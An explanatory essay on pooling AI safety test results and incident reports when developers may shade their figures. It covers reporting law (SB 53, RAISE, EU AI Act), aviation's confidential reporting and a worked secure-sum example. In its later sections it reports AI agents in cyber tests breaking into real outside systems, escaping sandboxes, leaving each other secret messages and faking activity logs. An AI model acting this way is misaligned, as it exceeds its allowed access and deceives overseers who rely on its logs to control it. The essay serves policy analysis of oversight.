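# Pooling AI safety test results and incident reports when developers may misreport

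## What is pooled, and how a report can mislead

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can or will do something dangerous. The developer or an outside tester gives the model a set of tasks, such as answering questions about pathogens or breaking into a simulated company network. A person, a program or another model then grades each attempt. The result is usually the percentage of attempts in which the model did the harmful thing.

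An incident report describes an event, such as an injury, a break-in, or a model evading its developer's controls. People disagree about which events to include. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) includes events that could have caused harm but did not. The European Union's AI Act asks developers to report mainly harm that has already occurred, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") models, defines "critical safety incident" to include deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. New York has adopted the same definition.

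One reason to pool test results and incident reports across companies is that the worst events are rare. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which its models had broken into real outside systems. That is about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a developer with 400 runs would have less than a 2 per cent chance of seeing even one such run. This estimate treats runs as independent, which they were not quite.

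Small samples also make estimates of common events imprecise. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions. The 95 per cent range for that score is 74 to 89, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. Four times as many questions would roughly halve the width of the range, provided they all measure the same thing.

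Failures also recur from one company to the next. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, several OpenAI models had reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). A regulator with many reports can also notice a harm that nobody thought to list in advance, which is the first reason *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives for collecting reports.

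### Three kinds of pool

A pool here is a collection of test results or incident reports from several developers, used to draw joint conclusions. A contributor is a developer whose results or reports are in the pool.

Some pools are incident collections, such as the public AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, keeps a smaller one, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR found 18 of them in its own tests, took 21 from Anthropic's system cards (safety documents released with a model) and three from an OpenAI blog post, and received two anonymously from companies. Anthropic therefore accounts for 21 of the 24 cases that developers had published, which may be because its models misbehave more than others or because it documents more incidents.

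Other pools hold test results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open repository that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, which are fixed tests with fixed scoring rules. Each record notes whether the developer or an outsider ran the test, since the two have different incentives. Some sharing is confidential, such as the exchange that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs among its member companies.

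The last kind is an assessment that one outside body compiles from several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote the public report, and the companies could not veto it. But they could redact information about themselves, or leave the exercise silently before approving any of it, so the material could still reflect their interests.

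### The four parts of a report

Suppose a developer reports that its model acted harmfully in *y* per cent of runs. That figure has four parts:

*y* = *θ* + *u* + *b* + *e*

Here *θ* is the quantity to estimate, the rate at which this model acts harmfully under agreed reference conditions. It may differ between developers' models. The term *u* is the effect of the test setup, which is everything besides the model that affects the result: prompts, tools, number of attempts, safeguards on or off, and the grader. Shading, *b*, is how much better the contributor has made the report look than the facts warrant. The term *e* is chance variation in which questions came up and how the model answered.

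A model might have a true rate of 12 per cent. Its developer always tests it with a safety filter on, which lowers the measured rate by four percentage points. Someone then drops a batch of awkward runs, which lowers it by three more, and luck raises it by one. The developer reports 6 per cent, and people outside the company see only that figure.

Medical statisticians have used a similar breakdown for years. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, distinguish between a study's "external" bias (it asked a somewhat different question from the one of interest) and its "internal" bias (it answered its own question badly). *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a study's result as the true value plus external bias plus internal bias. These terms match *u* and *b* only loosely, because internal bias includes honest mistakes, such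 as losing track of patients, and because Turner and colleagues explicitly exclude selective reporting, which they say analysts should address beforehand. Selective reporting is a large part of the concern with AI developers.

The equation also covers only reports that exist. If a developer doesn't notice an incident, or notices it but doesn't report it, there is no *y* to correct. The reporting fraction is the share of true incidents that a developer both detects and reports. If a company detects half of its incidents and reports 60 per cent of those, the fraction is 30 per cent, and 30 true incidents put nine reports in the pool. A company that has only nine incidents and reports them all adds the same number, so the two can't be told apart by their report counts.

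A developer can leave out an incident without acting in bad faith. Anthropic's July search, which it had delegated to an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. No pool could have included that break-in for the about seven months before Anthropic found it.

### Why the pool alone cannot separate setup from shading

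In each report, *u* and *b* appear only as a sum. Suppose one developer reports 3 per cent where its peers report about 11. It may have used a gentler setup, so that *u* is −8 and *b* is zero, or it may have used the same setup as its peers and understated its result by eight points. Any mixture of the two would also produce 3 per cent. Running the test more often doesn't help, because that shrinks only *e*. Adding contributors doesn't help either, because each adds one new number and two new unknowns.

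Honest differences in setup can produce large gaps between reported scores, so a large gap doesn't prove that a developer misreported its results. Batzner and colleagues recount that the same model, LLaMA 65B, scored 63.7 on a well-known knowledge test in one report and 48.8 in another because the testing software was different.

An analyst needs information from outside the reported scores to tell *u* from *b*. Turner and colleagues hold that statistical methods alone cannot determine how much uncertainty a systematic bias adds to a result, so they use expert judgement of each study, with a checklist of what the study did. This requires a record of what each study did, and for AI tests such records are usually incomplete. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results and found that at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing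 for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, test and metric. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders had reported 16.6 per cent of these settings on average and the developers had reported none.

A second measurement would also help, but 98.2 per cent of the model-and-benchmark pairs have only one reporting party. Where several organisations reported the same metric, results diverged by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of the 181 groups. That figure combines the effects of setup, shading and chance, so it can't be used to estimate shading. Safety benchmarks are less likely than most to rely solely on developers' reports. Only 0.8 per cent do, compared with 15.1 per cent of tests of AI agents.

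The most direct remedy is an audit, a check of the report against the underlying records or by repeating the test.

### Forms of shading

The simplest way a report can mislead is by omission. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that it has the final say over which parts of outside evaluators' reports go into its system cards, and that it shows evaluators its planned summaries before release (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). OpenAI could therefore leave findings out, though this isn't evidence that it has.

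A developer can mislead readers with true numbers by choosing favourable tests or measures. It might allow one attempt per question, although a determined criminal would rephrase the question a hundred times. If the model complies on 1 per cent of independent attempts, the developer reports 1 per cent, but the criminal has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A developer can also report measures that have little to do with safety, a practice that *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses under the name "safetywashing".

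Relabelling moves an event out of the reportable category. California's definition exempts deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it, so a company that says a test had that purpose may have nothing to report. A dispute in February 2026 raised a similar problem. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for high cyber risk. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only when such risk was accompanied by long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked, and conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). The disagreement may well have been honest, but whether the model complied depended on how the framework was read.

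Reporting an incident late can benefit a company as much as not reporting it, if the delay lasts until after a product launch. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. A developer that learns of one on 1 March but counts from the end of an internal review on 20 March gains 19 days. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's draft template has fields for an incident's start, end and detection dates but doesn't formally define those dates.

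A developer can also file a false report. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had hit her, and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise failed to disclose key details of the crash to the federal safety regulator, Claims Journal (2024) reported. The company later admitted to giving the regulator a false record to influence its investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The record was false largely because of what Cruise had left out, so the distinction between omission and falsehood is not sharp.

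### What a developer gains

A model that looks safe is easier to sell, gives legislators less reason to impose strict rules, and gives people who sue over injuries less evidence to cite. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues list damage to reputation and legal exposure among the obstacles to honest reporting. They add that a developer may hold back for fear that its rivals will, which would leave the candid company alone at a disadvantage. They also suggest that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. The Frontier Model Forum expects similar caution in voluntary exchanges. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it writes that companies "will rationally limit what they share" if taking part exposes them to reporting duties.

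Developers also have reasons to disclose, or even exaggerate, alarming results. Candour can improve a developer's reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for example, credits Anthropic with "industry-leading transparency". Alarming results can also help sell a model. The ability to find security holes is hazardous, but security teams want to buy it, so the model's maker has some reason to publish the highest score it can get. The same company might then overstate what its model can do and understate how often the model misbehaves, so an analyst cannot assume that *b* has the same sign from one test to the next.

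### Seven fictional developers

In an invented pool, seven developers, A to G, each run the same test 400 times with the same setup, so *u* is zero throughout. Their true rates of harmful action are 12, 10, 11, 9, 13, 12 and 10 per cent, averaging 11. Chance would typically move a result based on 400 runs by about 1.6 points, but to keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that an honest developer reports its true rate exactly. The pool has three shaded variants.

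| Reported rate, % | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 12 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 13 | 12 | 10 | 11.0 |
| F and G shade | 12 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 13 | 3 | 2 | 8.6 |
| A, B, F and G shade | 3 | 2 | 11 | 9 | 13 | 3 | 2 | 6.1 |
| All take three points off | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 8.0 |

When only F and G shade their results, their reports stand out, and a careful reader would suspect them. When four developers shade, the reader would suspect the wrong companies, because C, D and E, which reported honestly, look like the dangerous exceptions. When all seven subtract three points, no report stands out, because the gaps between developers are the same as in the honest pool. Seven truthful companies with slightly safer models could have produced the same row, and so could a grader that misses some of the harm.

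### Five views and two questions

People have proposed five ways to get reliable knowledge from such a pool. The first is to let developers share reports in confidence, on the theory that they will be frank when nobody can use the reports against them. The second is to require reports by law and punish false ones. The third is to take the reports as they come, adjust statistically for differences in setup, and limit how much any few reports can change the result. The fourth is to reward honesty, so that contributors gain most by reporting truthfully. The fifth is to have outsiders do the measuring instead of developers.

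The choice among them depends a good deal on how much contributors with a stake in the answer slant their reports, and on whether a rise in reported incidents comes from more incidents or from people looking harder.

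## The case for confidential, voluntary sharing

Supporters of confidential sharing argue that the people involved in a mistake usually know the most about it and often have the most to lose by describing it. They would therefore keep reports confidential, promise not to punish anyone based on them, and send useful lessons back to those who report. Their main example is American aviation, where such a system has run since 1976.

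On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control on the way into Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided hitting the same mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but no channel existed for warning other airlines. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* traces the idea of a national reporting system to that gap.

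In May 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited reports and offered to waive some punishments. Reynard writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation had misgivings about confiding in the body that could discipline them. The FAA asked NASA, the space agency, to collect the reports instead, because NASA can't fine a pilot or suspend a licence.

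Reynard, who directed NASA's system, also thinks that volunteers write better reports. He argues that compulsory systems may gather more reports, but that people who doubt how an authority will use a form tend to fill it in superficially. He doesn't compare the two kinds of report directly, but he says that more than 70 per cent of the about 297,000 reports NASA had received by the mid-1990s described human errors "confessed to" by the people who wrote in.

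### How the aviation system works

A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else can send a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). A strip on the form carries the sender's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and may call the sender with questions. They then delete anything that could identify the people involved, stamp the strip with the date and return it to the sender as proof of filing. NASA keeps no copy of the strip and eventually destroys the original report. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA doesn't let its analysts also work for the FAA or an airline.

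The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two protections for the sender. The FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to take enforcement action. It also waives fines and licence suspensions for the violation, even if it learns of the violation from another source. To qualify for the waiver, the person must have broken the rule inadvertently, had no violation on record in the previous five years, and reported within ten days of the violation or of when they should have noticed it.

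Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to federal accident investigators, with the names still on them. The waiver also excludes violations that reveal a lack of competence. Reynard thinks a reporting system could start without waiving penalties, but not without promising to keep reports out of enforcement.

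Reports lead to repairs. By the end of 2023, NASA had received about 2.07 million reports and sent 7,436 safety alerts. After one alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA can't order such changes, so it relies on the organisations it alerts to make them.

NASA and the FAA both warn against treating the number of reports as a measure of how often things go wrong. NASA says that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of events. The FAA says that they "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends", though they can be very effective for identifying hazards. Some people do not know about the system, and others do not bother to report. The waiver may also skew the sample, since it is most useful to pilots who suspect that someone else noticed the violation. The number of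 reports fell by 39 per cent between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but airlines had grounded much of their fleets in the pandemic, so the fall does not show that each flight became safer.

No one routinely checks the reports either. Reynard says that analysts may not contact other people to check a sender's account. Even honest accounts can be wrong. The FAA notes that senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. Unchecked errors matter less when a report describes something an airport can inspect, such as a painted marking, than when an analyst wants to add up the reports.

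### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum cites aviation and nuclear energy as industries whose experience AI companies can draw on. Before setting up its own exchange, it worked for about a year with its members' experts and lawyers on what they could share and what legal protection they would need. It also arranged briefings about material that members had already published, including several of Anthropic's findings about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement, which covers three categories of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

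- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws in models or their safeguards, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including who may be behind the attempts and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

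Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part. They may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing evaluations. For example, if one company found a prompt that made models explain how to grow a pathogen, it could share the prompt with the others, which could test it on their own models and fix any that answered.

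In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* adds that the exchange had helped the Forum write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum planned to try sharing with AI companies that are not members.

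In May 2026 the Forum distinguished information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. It describes information sharing as a continuing exchange in which companies, researchers and governments can all give and receive information. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular kind of event, usually because a law requires it, as some state laws now do. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it. The Forum wants to keep sharing and reporting separate, and told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

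The Forum also thinks that voluntary channels are generally better suited to near misses and other minor events. Companies may well share more of these events with each other this way. But outsiders might never see the near misses, which are usually more numerous than disasters and so more useful for estimating rates.

### What outsiders cannot check

In its accounts of the exchange, the Forum doesn't say how many items were shared, which companies supplied them, or whether anyone refused a request or checked what arrived. The February statement could be true even if one company had supplied nearly everything and the other five almost nothing. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on why AI companies keep safety work to themselves, notes that public information doesn't show how binding the agreement is or whether anyone enforces it. The Forum says the exchange has led to "concrete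 safety and security improvements", but it doesn't describe any in enough detail for an outsider to trace.

Some of this secrecy is necessary, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. But NASA protects the identity of the people who send it reports while publishing how many reports it receives, a searchable set of anonymised accounts, and some of the replies to its alerts. The Forum could publish yearly totals, the number of companies that contributed, and the usual delay before sharing without revealing how any attack works.

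OpenAI confirmed that it shares information through the Forum about adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a rival model to imitate an existing one, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies*. American officials estimate that this costs Silicon Valley's AI companies billions of dollars in annual profits. Because the companies share a commercial interest in stopping it, their cooperation is weak evidence that they would tell one another about their own failures.

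### Pilots and companies

NASA's reports come from individuals, "not business entities", according to NASA's *Supporting Statement*. Airlines forward most of them (about 107,100 of the 126,000 aviation reports that NASA expected in 2025), but they are still accounts by people who work in aviation. A pilot who reports a mistake may escape a fine, and has a personal interest in avoiding a fatal crash. A company has a product to sell, and promising to keep its report of a dangerous model confidential can't protect it from customers who learn of the danger some other way. NASA warns that organisations running their own reporting schemes may be tempted to suppress information that puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

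Another difference is that the Forum's members confide in their competitors, whereas pilots confide in an agency that doesn't run an airline. Keeping a report from the public may remove the fear of embarrassment, but not the fear of helping a rival. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests, speculatively in places, that a company might keep a safety technique to itself because the technique makes its model more useful or lets the company present itself as the only safe developer. The essay also cites interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025), who found that self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge.

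Anonymity would also be harder to provide. Deleting a name hides one pilot among many thousands, but if a report comes from one of six companies, a random guess at which one has a one-in-six chance of being right, even without the details. The details often matter too, because an analyst who wants to combine test results needs to know each test's setup, which may reveal whose model was tested. NASA weighed the same trade-off, and in 1995 it stopped removing the make and model of aircraft from its database.

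Companies sometimes report their own mistakes voluntarily. NLR's *Proliferation of voluntarily-submitted safety information* describes FAA programmes that offer airlines and their employees a regulatory incentive for submitting incident reports. The FAA can offer this incentive because it has power over the airlines, whereas the Forum can't waive a fine. A government could offer AI companies a similar bargain, or an independent body could take confidential reports from their engineers, which would be closer to NASA's system.

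The Forum's exchange may still work well for information that the recipient can test. A company that receives a jailbreak can try it within minutes, so a false report would gain the sender little. The recipient has no such test for the rates and counts that a pool would combine, such as a rival's claim that its model misbehaved in 3 per cent of runs or that it had no break-ins last year.

### Adding up figures without revealing them

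Companies could use secure multi-party computation to withhold their individual figures even from the organisation running the pool. These cryptographic methods let several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. The simplest version computes a total by splitting each company's number into random pieces.

Suppose companies A, B and C had 4, 7 and 2 incidents last year and want to know only the total. They agree to keep just the last two digits of every sum, so 104 counts as 4.

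1. Each company splits its count into three pieces. A picks 61 and 25 at random, then chooses 18 so that the pieces add up to 104, which counts as 4.
2. Each company keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others.
3. Each adds up the three pieces it now holds and announces the result.
4. Anyone can add the three announced numbers to get the total.

| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum, last two digits |
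|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of A's count | 61 | 25 | 18 | 4 |
| Pieces of B's count | 12 | 80 | 15 | 7 |
| Pieces of C's count | 39 | 50 | 13 | 2 |
| Announced, last two digits | 12 | 55 | 46 | 13 |

A sees only one piece of B's count, the 12, which was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. From the total, A can work out that B and C had nine incidents between them, but not how many each had. If A and C combined what they know, they could work out B's count. The method is also useless for two companies, because each could subtract its own count from the total to get the other's.

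The procedure can't ensure that the inputs are true. If B enters 0 instead of 7, the calculation still runs correctly and gives a total of 6. The secrecy also hides evidence of misreporting. In the invented pool of seven developers, F and G's low reports stood out beside the others, but a secure average would show only 8.6 per cent. Cryptographers can add a check that each input falls within a plausible range, but B's zero would pass it. They can also make each company lock in its figure so that an auditor can later compare it with the company's records, though the assurance then comes from the audit.

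Confidentiality may make companies more honest. A company can't improve its reputation for safety by understating its problems if nobody sees its individual figure. In a pool of seven, its understatement also lowers the average by only a seventh of that amount. The company may still want a low average, particularly if legislators are deciding whether to regulate the industry, and all seven would share that motive.

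### Antitrust limits

Competition law gives companies another reason for caution. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from testing together or sharing safety information, even where this would clearly do good. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law. Test results can also be commercially sensitive, since a rival could learn from them what an unreleased model can do, though a total pooled across companies reveals less.

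On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the complaint centres on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

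The suit is about the pace of development, not the exchange of test results, but the two could become hard to separate. If six companies learned from a shared pool that all their models had failed the same test, and all six then postponed their releases, a court might have to decide whether each had reacted independently to the evidence or they had agreed to delay.

Amodei had foreseen the problem, and in his essay he asked the US government to mediate safety talks between the companies "or at least enable" them through a narrow antitrust waiver. Some cooperation had already begun without a waiver. An OpenAI executive said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). A waiver would probably matter most for agreements to act together, such as a coordinated pause,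 which antitrust law might prevent (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It could also make companies' lawyers less nervous about pooling test results, but it wouldn't remove a company's incentive to keep quiet to protect its sales.

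## The case for compulsory reporting

In a voluntary pool each company decides what to contribute, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that reports nothing had nothing to report. Supporters of compulsory reporting want the law to specify which events companies must report, how soon and to whom.

California's legislature made the case for compulsory reporting in the findings that open *SB 53* (2025). It acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Voluntary reporting in health care also missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare, according to the *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

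A lack of disclosures can also mislead. In July 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, warned that other companies might have had such cases too. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

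A legal duty to report might also protect candid companies from less candid rivals. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly for this reason. In a letter reproduced in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), it warned that without the law, AI companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

### What California requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and adds duties for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

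1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

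"Catastrophic risk" means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

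The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Developers don't have to report the test setup, the number of runs, or how they noticed the problem, so an analyst who wanted to pool these reports may not have that information.

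Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer proposes. When they release a model, developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

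The public can't obtain incident reports or internal-use summaries through California's public records law. The legislature said it exempted them because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The office may pass incident reports to lawmakers, the governor, state agencies and the federal government.

A large developer that fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest such company. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the ban on false statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

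Employees provide another check, because the law protects them from retaliation if they tell the authorities that their employer has failed to report an incident. But according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal think tank LawAI, an employer that retaliates risks a state fine of only $10,000, in addition to any lawsuit the employee brings.

An earlier draft of the bill was stricter. In September 2025 lawmakers limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, dropped the independent audits that would have been required from 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also made internal-use assessments confidential. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) links the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Business groups still objected to the amended bill, arguing that a company might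 not know the facts within 15 days and that $1 million was too much for what might be a paperwork error.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use California's definition of a critical safety incident, but differ on deadlines and enforcement.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
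| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |

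New York's deadline is harder to postpone. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company that spent three weeks on an internal review would struggle to argue that the 72 hours began only when the review ended. New York's new office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to do so.

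The Illinois audits could matter more to anyone pooling reports, because auditors may be able to check a company's reports against its records. The law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The company must publish a high-level summary of the audit, and the state can request the full report. How much the audits improve incident data will depend on whether auditors search a company's logs for incidents or mainly check that it has a procedure for reporting them.

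### The European Union and Congress

The EU's AI Act defines reportable events more broadly. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for most other harms.

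These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the Act covers incidents during internal tests, when developers may have switched safeguards off.

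The United States has no equivalent federal law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. That same week OpenAI proposed writing the three states' rules into federal law and then barring states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). By early December Congress had passed none of the frontier AI bills before it.

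A single federal system could at least avoid double counting. From 2027, a company operating in all three states may have to report the same incident three times. California and New York will each publish anonymised annual figures, and a reader who added them together would count some incidents twice.

### Did the state definition cover the Hugging Face breach?

California's law had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an internal hacking test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the breach with the three states' shared definition and concludes that OpenAI arguably didn't have to report it.

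Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, either physical injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The breach caused no physical injury and only limited financial damage, so it could qualify only as the fourth kind, deception of the developer, which must meet three conditions.

For the incident to count, the models must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought that bypassing restrictions and trying to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers might qualify. But the models might just have been using every available means to solve the task, and in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The faked logs make it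 much easier to argue that the models deceived OpenAI.

The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test measured how well the models could hack in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI hadn't designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company, so they thought the breach arguably met this condition too. KQED read the exemption more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The wording supports Arnold and Llerena's reading, since it exempts only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception.

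Finally, the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet. Autonomous hacking makes a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in models' capabilities, and this breach fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's models had done both. A prosecutor could argue that an incident can reveal a risk of great harm without causing any.

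Because all three conditions must be met, companies can easily leave out doubtful cases. If a company's lawyers gave each condition an independent 70 per cent chance of being met, they would put the chance that the company had to report at only 34 per cent.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services took the narrow view, saying that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

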